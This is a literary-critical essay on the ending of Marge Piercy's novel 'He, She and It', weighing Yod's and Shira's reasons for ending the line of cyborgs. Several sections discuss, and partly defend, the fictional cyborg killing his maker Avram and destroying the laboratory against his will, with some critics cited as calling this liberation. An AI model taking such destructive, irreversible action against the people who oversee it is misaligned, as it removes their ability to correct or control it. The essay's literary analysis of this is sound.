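# The ending of Marge Piercy's "He, She and It": why Yod destroys the means of making more cyborgs and Shira does not rebuild him

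## What happens at the end of the novel

*He, She and It* is a 1991 science fiction novel by the American writer Marge Piercy. Its central figure is Yod, an artificial man whom a scientist builds as a weapon to defend a small town. Yod turns out to think, feel and love. At the end, he kills his maker and destroys himself and the laboratory so that nobody can build another like him. Shira Shipman, who loved him, later comes across copies of the records and plans to bring him back, but destroys the copies instead.

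Knopf published the book in the United States. In Britain it came out as *Body of Glass*, in a 1992 Penguin edition, and won the 1993 Arthur C. Clarke Award for the year's best science fiction novel. Some critics, including Booker (1994) in *Woman on the Edge of a Genre*, date the award to 1992. Piercy calls Yod a cyborg, a word that usually means a human being with machine parts. Molly Templeton, in the online magazine Reactor, points out that "android" would be the more technical term because Yod has no human parts, but most writers on the novel keep Piercy's word.

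### The world of the novel

The story takes place in 2059, in the former United States and Canada. National governments no longer exist. Twenty-three corporations, called "multis", divide the world among them, and their employees live under domes or on space platforms, safe from a poisoned climate. Nine tenths of the population live outside, in the Glop, a vast slum ruled by gangs. A few "free towns" belong to no corporation and, as Booker explains, usually stay independent by making something that several multis want to buy. Tikva, a mostly Jewish free town on the Atlantic coast, makes security software.

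Shira grew up in Tikva but works for Yakamura-Stichen, or Y-S, a multi with a dome in the Nebraska desert. Her field is the interface between people and large artificial intelligences. At the start of the novel, a Y-S court gives custody of her two-year-old son, Ari, to her former husband, Josh, who then takes the boy off the planet. Shira goes home to her grandmother Malkah, the software designer who raised her, and takes a job with Avram Stein, a scientist and the father of her first lover. The job turns out to be teaching Yod how to behave among people. Y-S is after Yod long before it openly asks for him. Haran (2003) notes in *Re-Visioning Feminist Futures* that Y-S had manipulated Shira's private life to get inside information about the cyborg, which she learns only later.

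The law in the novel's world forbids anyone to make something like Yod, though other artificial intelligence is common. Templeton lists smart houses that act as guards, robot messengers and even human-shaped machines of lesser intelligence, and describes the ban as one on AIs that can pass for human. Booker describes a broader, universal ban on humanoid robots, imposed because early experiments led to violent demonstrations by people who feared that the machines would make them obsolete. Fink (2021), in *Cyborg werden*, a German study of cyborgs in feminist theory and fiction, gives the novel's name for these events, the "cyber riots", and takes the ban to cover artificial intelligence in human form. These accounts differ on details, such as whether a dim robot with a human face would be illegal, but Yod is illegal under all of them. He is also an illegal weapon, because only the multis'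 security forces may have weapons. Avram therefore has to keep him secret, and Yod can leave the laboratory only if people take him for a man.

### How Avram and Malkah made Yod

Yod is Avram's tenth attempt, and his name is the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Of the nine that failed, some were too stupid to be useful and others were terribly violent. Templeton attributes the violence to the shock of becoming conscious all at once, with a full store of data and a strong drive to defend but no childhood. Yod remembers his own awakening as terrifying. According to Fink, Avram destroyed some of the earlier cyborgs and others destroyed themselves. Yod knows this, and Fink reports that Piercy compares his knowledge to a human's knowledge of death.

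Two people with different aims wrote Yod's program. Avram wanted a protector for Tikva, and Malkah describes his ideal, in a passage Booker and Fink both quote, as "pure reason, pure logic, pure violence". Avram brought Malkah in after his earlier cyborgs failed. She built in a delay so that Yod became aware gradually, which seems to have kept him from failing as they had. She also gave him a need for connection and a love of knowledge, including knowledge of people. As part of his education, she told him the story of the golem, a clay man whom a rabbi in Prague brings to life to protect the Jews of the ghetto.

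Yod has both the drives Avram gave him and those Malkah added, and Fink notes that Yod finds killing as satisfying as sex or learning something new. He can form his own wishes and opinions and rewrite parts of himself, but according to Fink he cannot change the part that makes him a weapon. Avram eventually shut Malkah out of the project because he disliked her approach, which Haran calls subversive. Shira took over Yod's lessons, during which they became lovers.

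Avram also kept a way to destroy Yod. Every cyborg in Yod's series has a self-destruct code in its circuits, which sets off an explosion that can do as much damage as a bomb. Shira knows about the code from reading Avram's logs, according to the account of chapters 25 to 28 in SuperSummary's study guide, *He, She and It*. Avram can trigger it from a distance at any time. Fink considers this the one difference between Yod and a human being that really matters, because plenty of people are not their own masters, but nobody can delete them by pressing a button.

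In the same chapters, Avram wants Yod to stay in the laboratory, but Yod has already cleared himself a room in the basement of the building, and Avram reluctantly gives way. When Shira argues that Yod should have wages, Avram dismisses the idea. By this stage, well before the end, the reader knows that Yod carries a bomb and that Avram keeps detailed written records, and the ending depends on both.

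### From the rescue of Ari to the two explosions

Y-S first goes after Tikva through the Net, a computer network where people meet and work as if in a physical place. Y-S raiders attack Malkah there, and Yod saves her. Y-S then offers Shira a new custody hearing on neutral ground. The meeting ends in a fight that kills the Y-S delegates. Shira's mother, Riva, a data pirate who had come to protect her, also appears to die, but she later turns up alive, working with a resistance group in the Glop. Shira and Yod break into the Y-S network and find files showing that the company plans to hold Ari hostage until Shira betrays the town and gives up Yod.

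Shira and Yod decide to take back her son, Ari. In chapters 37 to 40, according to SuperSummary, they cross the continent by public transport, hired vehicle and freight train, and enter the Y-S dome disguised as gardeners, since officials barely notice service workers. They recover Ari, and Yod kills Josh. Haran writes that Shira accepts responsibility for the death because she had not warned Yod to spare Josh, and that she hides the circumstances from her son. On the journey out, she has already concluded that she will soon have to free Yod from Avram.

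Shira and Yod have a short spell of something like family life in Tikva before Y-S demands that the town hand over Yod in exchange for its safety. Avram agrees because, according to SuperSummary, he believes he can simply build an eleventh cyborg. Yod agrees to a plan to go to Y-S as if Tikva had given in, and to blow himself up when he gets there.

That part of the plan works. Yod goes to Y-S and dies along with several of its executives. According to Booker, the war with Tikva costs the company most of its top management and damages its central database. Haran is more cautious about what the town has gained, since other multis will eventually compete to take Y-S's place.

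At the same moment, another explosion in Tikva destroys Avram's laboratory and its records and kills Avram. Yod arranged this explosion, and he leaves Shira a message explaining it, in which he says that a weapon should not be conscious. Malkah's story about Prague ends similarly, with the rabbi turning the golem he made back into clay, though the rabbi survives.

### Whether Yod volunteers or obeys

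Accounts of the ending leave unclear how freely Yod goes to his death. SuperSummary's plot overview says he agrees to a plan to destroy himself, which makes his death sound voluntary. Haran and Kluchin both write that he "self-destructs", Kluchin in *The Cyborg and the Golem*, an essay that reads the novel alongside Jewish legend, but neither discusses who sets off the code. Booker mentions Yod's destruction without saying who causes it.

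Yod agrees to the plan, but "volunteers" is too strong a word for what he does, whether he or Avram actually triggers the code. The plan does fit the purpose Avram built into him, which is to protect Tikva. However, the person asking for his agreement can kill him by remote control and has already promised him to the enemy. A refusal would probably have led only to the same explosion in a less useful place.

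Avram can't have ordered the explosion in the laboratory. He accepted the loss of Yod because he expected to use his equipment and notes to work on a replacement. The trap didn't need the explosion either, since the executives would have died anyway. Yod may have had little choice about dying, but he chose to end the whole line of cyborgs with his death and to kill Avram. The explosion, not the attack on Y-S, is the first of the two refusals.

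### The copies that survive

Yod does not completely destroy the means of making more cyborgs. He misses copies of some of the records, which Shira finds afterwards. Some accounts of the novel leave this out. Kluchin writes that Yod takes Avram with him so that no more of his kind can be made, and doesn't mention what Shira finds. Haran first writes that Yod will not rise again because he has destroyed the means of his making, but corrects this in her next paragraph.

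Shira finds them after the war, when the household has broken up. Malkah has gone overseas with Nili, an artificially enhanced woman warrior, to a hidden community whose technology can restore her failing sight. Shira has taken over her grandmother's work as overseer of Tikva's Base, the town's part of the Net, and has begun to think of the town as home. She has, in Booker's words, "all of the necessary data and material" to recreate Yod, and could even adjust him a little to suit herself.

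At first Shira means to rebuild Yod. According to Fink, the new cyborg would follow Yod's design but would be only her lover and companion, not a protector. In Fink's account Shira plays with the idea but doesn't act on it, while in SuperSummary's overview she starts work and only slowly changes her mind. Either way, she gives up the plan because she decides she has no right to make him again.

The summaries also conflict on what Shira then does with the records. According to the SuperSummary overview, she puts Avram's notes "aside", which would leave them available for someone else to build a cyborg. But Haran, who analyses the novel at length in her doctoral thesis, writes that Shira chooses "to destroy the means to create another Yod". Booker and Fink say only that she doesn't rebuild him, which fits either version. This report follows Haran's version because a long study of the novel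 is better evidence than a short plot overview.

Yod's attempt to make his replication impossible therefore fails. He sacrifices himself and kills Avram, but the instructions for building him are still in Tikva with Shira, who has the strongest motive to use them. With Avram dead and Malkah on the other side of the world, nobody is left who could order her to rebuild him or forbid it. The line of cyborgs ends only when Shira destroys the copies of the instructions.

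## Yod's reasons: a weapon should not be conscious

Yod explains himself in a recorded message, which he asks Shira not to play until he is dead. She watches it on the day of the two explosions, after the townspeople put out the fire in Avram's laboratory. Yod tells her that he has killed Avram as well as himself, and he gives his purpose: "I want there to be no more weapons like me" (quoted in Honey, *Change for the Machines*, 2015).

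Yod says that a weapon should not be conscious, should not be able to suffer for what it does or regret it, and should not grow attached to people. Human soldiers can sometimes refuse to obey, but he never had that choice. He tells Shira to forget him, because he was a mistake, and to bring up her son.

### The argument step by step

Yod is saying goodbye, and he leaves some of his reasoning unstated. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

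1. A weapon has to harm whomever its owner chooses, whether or not it agrees.
2. A conscious being that can love and feel regret will suffer from doing this.
3. It is wrong to make a being that has to do such things and cannot refuse.
4. Yod is a being of this kind, and any cyborg that Avram builds from the same records will be another.
5. Therefore nobody should build another, and Yod should destroy the means of doing so.

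The argument depends mainly on the claim that Yod cannot refuse. The fact that he can suffer and feel regret is not enough, because every human being is liable to both, and few people conclude that nobody should have children. Some soldiers suffer for years over what they did in war, but a soldier can at least desert, surrender or disobey, even if the punishment is severe. Avram can blow Yod up from a distance and would not regard this as killing anyone. As Honey points out, Avram considers Yod "a tool" that he has the right to destroy.

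Yod objects mostly to what happens to someone who can feel and is used as a weapon, and much less to what happens to the people the weapon kills. Somebody who cared only about the victims would object just as strongly to an ordinary bomb, which feels nothing. Yod doesn't ask Tikva to disarm, although by then its people have weapons and Nili has trained them to fight.

Avram had already tried something close to a cyborg without feelings. Malkah had no part in his earlier cyborgs, and Honey recounts that he brought her in after one of them murdered his assistant. Her additions made Yod stable enough to use, but they also made him capable of loneliness and desire. Avram might still have succeeded without her methods, but his nine failures suggest that an eleventh cyborg would have been either another uncontrollable killer or another Yod.

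Heather Hicks has twice approached the novel through the subject of work. The title of *Striking Cyborgs* (2002) puns on hitting and going on strike, and the subtitle of *A Cyborg's Work Is Never Done* (2009) groups cyborgs with workaholics and feminists. Yod's refusal is partly like a strike, since Avram pays him nothing and he finally withdraws his labour for good. But strikers usually stop work to bargain and expect to return on better terms, whereas Yod makes no demands and carries out the last job Avram gives him.

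### The pleasure Yod takes in fighting

Yod also has reason to distrust himself, because he likes killing. Nguyen (2022), in *Feminist Memorializations in Marge Piercy and Rafael Carter*, notes that Yod reacts to a fight against Y-S drones with "intense pleasure", because killing is part of his programming, and that the pleasure frightens him.

Yod still enjoys fighting, even after living among people who love him. Near the end, Y-S sends assassins into Tikva before its own deadline has passed, and according to SuperSummary, Yod delights in his difficult duels with them. Yet he regrets killing Josh, Shira's former husband, and tells her he had little choice because Josh was calling for help. Malkah's additions seem to have given him remorse without removing his pleasure in fighting.

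Avram designed Yod to enjoy combat, which makes it harder for Yod to refuse to fight than the self-destruct code alone would. The code threatens him from outside, but the pleasure makes him want to fight, so Avram has less need to force him. Human soldiers may also come to enjoy combat, but their commanders did not design them to.

Nguyen treats Yod's fear of this pleasure as the reason he blows himself up. That fear explains the explosion in the laboratory better than the one at Y-S. According to SuperSummary, Yod agrees to go to Y-S because the attacks will otherwise continue until somebody he loves is dead. He might have agreed for that reason even if he hated fighting. But the pleasure is a fault in the design, so any cyborg Avram built from the same records would probably share it, and Yod knows from experience that a good upbringing doesn't remove it.

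### What Yod learns from the golem

Joseph, the golem in Malkah's story, serves his maker, Rabbi Judah Loew, much as Yod serves Avram. When a mob breaks down the ghetto gate, Joseph seizes the mob's battering ram, swings it like a club and kills the mob's leader. Fifty-three Jews die in the battle, but the ghetto survives and its people hail Joseph as a hero. He repairs the gates and begins to hope that Chava, the rabbi's granddaughter, loves him.

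Judah, however, has started to worry about the golem he has made. Joseph might outlive him by hundreds of years and has no task left now that the danger is over. The rabbi sends him to the attic on a pretext and tells him to lie down. Joseph protests, but his body will not obey him, and he pleads while Judah chants and Joseph's features slowly disappear. *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, describes popular retellings in which the golem cannot speak. Piercy's golem can, so Judah has to listen to him beg.

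Kluchin describes both Joseph and Yod as moral and emotional men whom others expect to function as weapons. Both also think of themselves as Jews, fit to join a minyan, the group of ten men that Jewish law requires for certain prayers. A committee of rabbis in Tikva is still considering whether Yod can be a Jew when he dies.

Templeton, in her essay for Reactor, calls Malkah's story a lesson and a warning about living at a maker's mercy. She also notes that Joseph, unlike Yod, cannot change himself. Joseph does everything his maker asks, but this doesn't save him, because the rabbi has no use for him once the job is done.

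Yod could also learn from what Judah does with Joseph's clay body. The rabbi keeps it intact in a locked attic in case a later generation needs it, and Malkah believes that someone could now wake Joseph again. Yod tries to make sure that nobody can keep him in reserve as a weapon, and he doesn't leave the decision to his maker.

It is hard to say how much of this Malkah intended. Nguyen thinks that Malkah is passing on Jewish principles such as community and self-defence, and that stories of the golem and of Frankenstein's creature make Yod long for citizenship and a family. Arthur Waskow, in a 1992 review available as the Shalom Center's *Marge Piercy*, argues that the golem story affects Yod at a different level from his programming, one involving "what seems to be free will". This seems right, because the story contains no instructions. Joseph never harms the rabbi, and Yod has to work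 out for himself what Joseph might have done differently.

### A promise that the violence will not be repeated

Nguyen gives the most favourable reading of Yod's actions, drawing on transitional justice, the study of how societies deal with past atrocities. United Nations guidelines from 2005 say that victims of gross human rights violations should receive remedies including compensation and guarantees that the violations will not happen again. Nguyen sees Yod's death as such a guarantee. By destroying the laboratory, he prevents Tikva, Y-S or any other corporate state from using cyborgs to expand its military power.

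This reading is persuasive because Yod doesn't trust even Tikva with the means of making more cyborgs, though he loves people in the town and dies defending it. Tikva has just used a cyborg to defeat a much larger enemy, so its people would have good reason to want another the next time a multi threatened them.

Some details fit less well. A guarantee of non-repetition normally comes from the government or army responsible for the violence, and Yod is only partly in that position. He did the killing, but Avram built him to do it and gave him no way out. Nguyen also expects Yod to become part of Tikva's collective memory as an example of an ethical way of life, whereas Yod asks Shira to forget him. At least in Malkah's case, the novel supports Nguyen, since she stays up the night before her eye operation telling a friend about Yod.

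Avram's death is a more serious problem. Nguyen writes that Yod destroys the laboratory and with it "the bioengineering intelligence behind his creation", but doesn't discuss that he kills a man to do so. If Yod's aim is to end violence, the killing needs its own justification.

### Whether Yod had to kill Avram

Yod kills Avram partly to stop him from building an eleventh cyborg, which Avram expects to do but has not started. Most accounts of justified killing in defence of others require that the threat is imminent and that nothing less than killing would stop it. It is doubtful whether either condition holds here.

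Destroying only the records would have set Avram back a long way. He had needed ten attempts to produce Yod, and the tenth succeeded because of Malkah, who by then opposed him and regretted her part in the work. He would have had to start again without her, largely from memory. Avram had also already told the town Council about Yod, and it could have forbidden him to try again.

In Yod's favour, none of these obstacles was reliable. Avram had built ten cyborgs in secret in defiance of a worldwide ban, so an order from the Council might not have stopped him. The Council was also slow. It was still debating whether Yod was a citizen when Avram announced that Y-S was attacking, and it carried on debating. Yod was about to die, so he had no time to see what Avram would do. If the earlier cyborgs were persons too, Avram had already killed some of them.

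An attack on the records alone would probably have failed, because Avram would still have had the logs that Shira later finds and the skill to use them. But Yod didn't know he had missed any logs, so they can't have been his reason for killing Avram.

Yod did have allies who would survive him. Before he leaves, he makes Shira and Malkah promise to stay at home until he has destroyed himself, which keeps them away from the laboratory. He doesn't ask them to watch Avram or to take the matter to the Council. Killing Avram also leaves his son, Gadi, whom Nguyen counts as part of Yod's family, without a father. Shira had earlier warned Yod not to let his frustration with Avram turn into violence, and that frustration may have played some part in the killing.

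Yod's case for destroying the laboratory is therefore much stronger than his case for killing Avram. Yod gives good reasons in his message for stopping the work, but they don't show that only Avram's death could stop it. Killing is also the solution one would expect from Yod, since Avram built him to deal with threats by force.

### Whether the refusal is his own

If Yod's programming partly explains why he kills Avram, it might also partly explain his whole refusal. Avram programmed Yod to protect Tikva and then told him to die for it, and Yod does both. Templeton accepts this difficulty, arguing that Yod controls his own story but also completes his programming, and that nobody can separate the two.

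The explosion in the laboratory is better evidence of Yod's freedom than his mission to Y-S, which he was under pressure to carry out. SuperSummary notes that Avram had programmed Yod never to harm Avram, so Yod overcomes one part of his programming while obeying an order to die. In *The Secret of the Cyborgs*, an essay for a 2016 exhibition about golems at the Jewish Museum Berlin, Battegay sees Yod's break with his maker as a liberation. Battegay argues that Yod shows the other characters they can change realities that had seemed fixed.

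A sceptic could answer that Yod's rebellion is also programmed. A cyborg built to protect others and to need connection might well want to save future cyborgs from a life like his own, and Honey similarly describes Yod as determined that no others should suffer his fate. On this view, Yod is only applying his instructions to a group his makers hadn't considered.

Templeton has a good reply: people are programmed too, mostly by stories. Shira grew up believing that the women in her family always gave their children to their own mothers to raise. Malkah had made this up to explain why Shira's mother was not raising her. Shira also told herself for years that she could never love anyone else as she had loved Gadi. These stories shaped what she wanted, but her choices were still hers, and she could revise the stories when she learned more. Yod has a similar ability, within limits. He starts with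 a drive to defend Tikva and a tale about a golem, and he reaches a conclusion that neither of his makers planned.

Yod argues that he had no choice about obeying Avram, yet he defies him about as completely as anyone could. Perhaps he could have refused all along, in which case he was more like a human soldier than he admits. Most likely, the threat of the self-destruct code worked only while he hoped to go on living, so Avram could no longer coerce him once he had agreed to die. In theory, Yod could have killed Avram earlier and lived, but he would have won his freedom through the kind of violence he feared in himself, and Y-S would still have been demanding him.

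## Shira's reasons: a person should not be made to order

Yod argues only against conscious weapons, and Shira has no use for a weapon by the time she finds the surviving records, because Y-S is in ruins and Tikva is fairly safe. She wants a lover, and she could presumably build one without the drive to defend the town, the pleasure in killing or the self-destruct code. Such a cyborg would never have to harm anybody, so most of Yod's case against making him would not apply, and Shira needs her own reason for deciding not to do it.

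### How Shira changes her mind

Shira finds Avram's logs by accident while spring cleaning. She is lonely. According to SuperSummary, she has grieved for months and has slept with Gadi, her first lover, mainly because she was tired of grieving and could no longer think of a reason not to. Both were a little disappointed.

The logs delight her, and she rushes off to get started. In a passage Haran quotes, she thinks that she will make someone "to love her as she wanted to be loved", who will belong to her alone. She has dreamed of this since adolescence, when she felt that she belonged "body and soul" to Gadi, and he left her. Yod had already given her some of what she wanted. Waltonen, in *Loving the Other in Science Fiction by Women*, quotes an earlier passage in which Shira enjoys knowing that Yod "would not tomorrow decide she was not good enough". She compares him to a well-designed machine,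 then decides this is unfair, because no man has ever responded to her so well.

Shira's plan would change why the cyborg loves her, as well as his job. Yod came to love her while she was teaching him, but the new cyborg would love her because she had designed him to.

On her way, she comes to the empty space where the laboratory used to be and remembers Yod's message. She realises she cannot make "a being to serve her, even in love". She also notices how much her excitement resembles Avram's, and fears that she too will feel entitled to make someone "who belongs to me as a child never does and never should". As Haran explains, this fear is why she destroys the logs instead of putting them back in a drawer. She has now felt Avram's obsession and doesn't trust herself to resist it later. Once the logs are gone, she believes she has set Yod free.

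Critics find three reasons, not all equally strong, for Shira not to rebuild Yod in this short episode: he didn't want anyone to copy him, a copy would not really be Yod, and it is wrong to make someone so that he will love you.

### Respect for Yod's wish

Shira stops outside the ruined laboratory because she remembers Yod's message. SuperSummary treats her decision not to rebuild him partly as an act of respect, because she accepts the last wish of someone she loved rather than overruling it as a machine's output.

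Yod's wish is a good reason to hesitate, but probably not a decisive one. He asked for no more weapons like him, and a gentle lover might not count as one. He also says more broadly, in a line quoted by Wu (2008) in *Motherhood in Feminist Science Fiction*, "I destroy the capacity to replicate me", and Shira would be replicating him whatever job she gave the copy. But she doesn't treat all his requests as binding, since he also told her to forget him and she hasn't.

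How much Yod's wish counts also depends on whether the new cyborg would be Yod. Most people would agree that he should have the final say on whether anybody brings him back, but it is much less clear that he can forbid Shira from ever making somebody else.

### Whether a copy would be Yod

SuperSummary argues that a new cyborg would not be Yod, even if he looked and sounded the same, because he would have different experiences and a different understanding of the world. The guide attributes this thought to Shira. The lines that Haran and Waltonen quote don't show her thinking this, although she imagines making "a being" and not Yod himself.

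The argument is sound, whoever made it. The logs are instructions for building a cyborg, and nothing in the critics' accounts suggests that they contain Yod's memories. The new cyborg would start out knowing nothing of Malkah's story about Prague, the journey to rescue Ari or Yod's months with Shira. Shira also intends to change his character. He would be something like Yod's identical twin, raised separately and deliberately changed in some ways.

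A cyborg rebuilt from the logs would not be Yod in the way that a person with amnesia can still be the same person. Someone with amnesia keeps the same body and brain, and Yod's no longer exist. Only his design survives, and Shira could use it more than once. If she built two cyborgs from the logs, they could not both be Yod, and there would be no reason to pick one over the other.

Because a new cyborg would not be Yod, Shira could not use her best excuse for building one, that she was rescuing him from death. This doesn't show that making a new person would be wrong, and it even weakens the appeal to Yod's wish, because she would not be bringing him back against his will. But it does show why it would be wrong to treat the new cyborg as a replacement. Before Yod leaves for Y-S, Avram tells him, in a speech Haran quotes, that "there will be more of you, I promise". Avram means this as a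 comfort, as if one cyborg of the series were as good as another. Shira would be agreeing with him if she built a substitute and called him Yod.

### Making someone in order to be loved

Shira's last and strongest reason, which she states herself, is that a person should not be made to order. This extends Yod's main complaint, that he could not refuse to fight, because a cyborg designed to love Shira could not refuse to love her.

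It is fair to ask whom this would harm. The new cyborg might be perfectly happy, since he would have what he wanted most, Shira's company. He could hardly complain that she had made him worse off by building him, because otherwise he would never have existed.

But a person can be content and still be used. Yod's pleasure in fighting made it easier to use him as a weapon, but no fairer. Love could work the same way. Shira would not need a self-destruct code, because her cyborg would never want to leave, and his happiness would help keep him there.

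Malkah reaches much the same view before Yod dies. She asks him to forgive her for helping to make him, and concludes that "No life is for us but for itself". Wu quotes Malkah telling Nili that it is a disaster to create a conscious being as "any kind of tool", meant only to fill other people's needs. A lover Shira made to cure her loneliness would be a tool in this sense, even if she treated him kindly.

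If manufacturing love is wrong, Shira may already have benefited from that wrong, because Yod's love for her came partly from his programming. Malkah gave him his need for connection and, as Booker notes, his considerable skill at pleasing a partner.

The best answer is that Malkah gave Yod a general need for love and left open whom he would love. While reading Malkah's notes, Shira works out that her grandmother was Yod's lover before Shira arrived, and she is furious. Yet the discovery shows that nobody designed Yod to love Shira in particular. Human beings also begin with a need for love that they didn't choose and that isn't for any particular person.

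This answer doesn't clear Shira completely. She liked that Yod could not tire of her. Waltonen observes that her word for him changes from "it" to "him" to "mine", and takes the change as a sign that she accepts him. Lovers often say "mine", but Avram also thinks of Yod as his, meaning his property. Shira doesn't fully give up the idea of owning Yod until she destroys the logs.

### Booker on the manufactured ideal woman

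Booker reads the ending as Piercy's reply to an old male fantasy. In Greek myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his statue of a woman, later known as Galatea, and a goddess brings her to life. Booker sees Galatea as the first of many artificial women whom men have made to suit themselves, and Yod as a parody of them with the sexes reversed. Yod is tender and tireless, and gets his pleasure mostly from giving it. His skin has no blemishes and his body has no smell, which Booker takes as a joke about men's disgust at women's bodies. Booker concedes that Yod is less interesting if taken literally as an ideal man.

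Piercy was not the first to reverse the sexes. Booker compares Yod with Davy, an artificial man in Joanna Russ's novel *The Female Man* (1975), whom a woman called Jael keeps mainly for sex. Booker argues that Shira refuses a similar arrangement, the kind men enjoyed in the older stories, because she recognises that "no one has the right to create sentient beings" to their own specifications. She learns to find fulfilment in her own emotional and intellectual abilities instead of in an ideal man.

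Wu discusses two other parts of the novel that support this reading. One is Yod's position under Avram, which Wu compares to that of a woman whose father or husband owns her. The other is a subplot in which Gadi, who works in the entertainment industry, secretly records Nili exercising and sends the recording to his employers. They want to make her a star, but she refuses, saying, "I don't want to be a toy". If Gadi has no right to turn Nili into a fantasy for other people, it is hard to see how Shira could have the right to build one for herself.

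Booker explains convincingly why Shira refuses but makes her sound happier than she is. Shira gives up something she badly wants and gets nothing in its place. She now has absorbing work in charge of Tikva's Base, following the advice Malkah gave her when Gadi left her at seventeen, to "work in the centre and love to the side". But if that work had fulfilled her, she would not have rushed off to build a lover, or needed to destroy the logs to stop herself. She also has no obvious alternative to a cyborg lover. In a passage that Wu quotes, Haran complains that the novel seems "at a loss to recuperate masculinity", and Wu agrees that its human men hardly change.

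Booker also states the principle more broadly than Shira does. He objects to anyone making a conscious being to specification, while she objects to making one who would serve and belong to her. The difference matters when the being is a child.

### How raising a child differs from specifying a person

Children don't agree to be born, and parents have them for their own reasons and then spend years shaping them. If it is wrong for Shira to make a person without his consent and to suit herself, it is not obvious why it is acceptable to have children. Waltonen takes the book's message to be that nobody should be controlled by another person, but applied strictly, that would rule out raising a young child.

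Piercy makes this objection harder to dismiss by giving the women in Shira's family rather doubtful reasons for having children. Malkah had Riva on a whim, as a souvenir of a happy affair with her professor. Riva conceived Shira by artificial insemination and tells her, "you were sort of my gift to Malkah". Shira had Ari in the hope of repairing her marriage.

Near the end, Shira even describes herself as if she were a machine, telling Yod that her "maternal programming" makes her willing to sacrifice anyone to Ari. The critic June Deery, whom Wu quotes, writes that Piercy uses the cyborg to ask "what it means to be a person" and how this relates to birth. Judging by this family, personhood can't depend on children's consent or on their parents having pure motives.

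The two cases differ in how far the maker's purpose becomes part of the person made. Ari didn't save the marriage. Shira, the gift to Malkah, grew up and went to work for Y-S. Malkah battled Riva's will constantly while bringing her up, and eventually accepts that her daughter "was what she wanted to be". These children were free of their parents' plans because the plans were never part of them. Malkah draws a similar contrast, in words that recall the golem, when she says that a mother shapes her clay "in blind hope" while an artist "creates with open eyes".

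But unpredictability can't be the whole difference between a child and a cyborg. Yod surprised his makers as much as any child could when he killed Avram, and parents may sometimes control how a child turns out. Y-S routinely induces labour in the eighth month and conditions the babies while they finish developing outside the womb. Haran infers that this tailors them to the company's social and physical norms. Shira carried Ari for the full nine months because she distrusted the conditioning, so she had refused to have a person made to order years before she found the logs.

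Shira states both a fact and a rule when she says that a child "never does and never should" belong to its parent. The methods used at Y-S might one day change the fact by letting a parent decide whom a child will love or what it will live for. The rule would still hold, because the parent would have no more right to decide these things than Shira has with a cyborg.

Avram ignores the rule that a person should not be made to order. Haran reports that Gadi thinks his father built Yod largely because Gadi was so hard to manage. After Gadi disappoints them, Avram thinks of manufacturing a more obedient son, and Shira later thinks of manufacturing a more faithful lover.

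The rule still leaves parents a lot of room. Haran borrows the sociologist Evelyn Nakano Glenn's definition of mothering as a relationship in which one person "nurtures and cares for another". Glenn also warns against assuming that mother and child have the same interests. On this view, parents may teach a child a language, manners and a religion, as long as they do it mainly for the child's sake and prepare the child to manage without them. Shira would be shaping her cyborg for her own sake and hoping that he never managed without her. Some human parents also bring up children mainly for their own benefit, but that is a reason to criticise them and wouldn't excuse Shira.

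Nili's community, where women clone their daughters and alter their genes, is the hardest case for Booker's version of the principle. If nobody may make a conscious being to specification, these women are doing wrong. Shira's narrower objection does not necessarily apply to them, since several mothers raise each child and many of the changes help the children survive in a poisoned land. Still, Nili says that her people have created themselves partly "to hold our land", which is fairly close to what Avram wanted Yod to do for Tikva.

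## How far the refusal extends

Yod objects to making conscious weapons, and Shira objects to making a person who would belong to her. The ending could be read as rejecting only conscious weapons, conscious tools of any kind, or all artificial persons, including any that a maker meant to set free. The evidence best supports the second reading, though some events in the plot suggest a broader refusal than any character states.

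### Whether only weapons are wrong

The best evidence that Yod objects only to weapons is his speech to the town Council before Y-S's final attack, in which he asks to be released from his duty to kill and recognised as someone who thinks and feels. Botelho (2017) takes the title *I Am Also a Person* from this speech. Yod wants to go on living in Tikva and to stop being a weapon. A being who thought that no artificial person should exist would hardly make such a request.

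Yod has worried about being a weapon for some time. Botelho describes an earlier scene in which he leaves a synagogue service, where he feels he belongs, distressed that he has been praying for peace when he is a weapon. Shira tells him that he is one "only for defense", an answer that doesn't satisfy even her. Botelho concludes that Yod's last message condemns the function his makers gave him, not his creation.

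But if the novel rejects all conscious weapons, Nili is hard to explain. She is an enhanced warrior who comes to Tikva with Shira's mother, Riva, who calls her "a very well made bomb" in a line Fink cites. Nili has weapons built into her body and reflexes no ordinary human could match. She also loves her daughter and forms attachments easily. She is as much a conscious weapon as Yod, yet Malkah holds her up as a model.

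Unlike Yod, Nili can refuse. Nobody can blow her up from a distance, and when Gadi urges her to become a star, she cites "my own goals and the aims of my people". Yod's argument already depended on his inability to refuse, and the comparison with Nili suggests that this inability matters more than the fighting. If so, his objection should also apply to making a conscious servant who never hurts anyone.

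### Malkah's verdict

Malkah draws this conclusion near the end, when she decides that Yod was right. Her objection to making a conscious being as "any kind of tool" covers more than weapons. In the same passage, which Botelho quotes, she thinks it better for people to become "partial machines" than to build machines with feelings and keep them under control. She calls Nili "the right path".

As worded, Malkah's objection covers only machines that both feel and remain under control, not all artificial persons. It doesn't cover machines that feel nothing, so she has no reason to give up designing software. It also doesn't cover machines that feel and are free. Malkah compares controlling a feeling machine with enhancing a human being, and she doesn't discuss making a feeling machine and setting it free.

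Kluchin gives a broader version, in which the survivors prefer Nili to the "ultimate hubris" of trying to build a cyborg human. If hubris were the problem, Avram and Malkah would have been wrong to make Yod even if they had freed him on his first day. But "hubris" is Kluchin's word, and the lines Botelho quotes are about control. Botelho points out that Yod's makers were trying to protect their town, not to outdo nature. Botelho contrasts the novel with the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–9), in which an old commander blames a war with intelligent machines on people who "decided to play God". On Botelho's reading, Piercy doesn't present the making of Yod as a sin of this kind.

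Malkah's rule leaves some awkward cases. Botelho describes the computers that run people's homes in the novel as semi-conscious. They exist to serve, and people rely on them every day. If they feel anything, they are conscious tools too, and the rule would seem to require everyone to live differently. Applying it therefore depends on being able to tell whether a machine feels anything, which took Shira weeks of close contact with Yod.

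### Nili as the alternative

Nili comes from the Black Zone, the part of the Middle East that a nuclear war left uninhabitable. Israeli and Palestinian women survive there in a hidden underground community, and they have sent her to find out whether the outside world is ready to learn of them. Fink explains that her name is a Hebrew acronym from a biblical verse that says the Glory of Israel does not lie. A Jewish spy ring that helped Britain against the Ottoman Empire in the First World War had the same name.

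A woman gave birth to Nili, but her community's scientists alter egg cells before pregnancy and modify the babies again after birth. The results are so striking that Shira asks her mother whether Nili is a machine. Nili moves faster than a person should be able to, much as Yod does.

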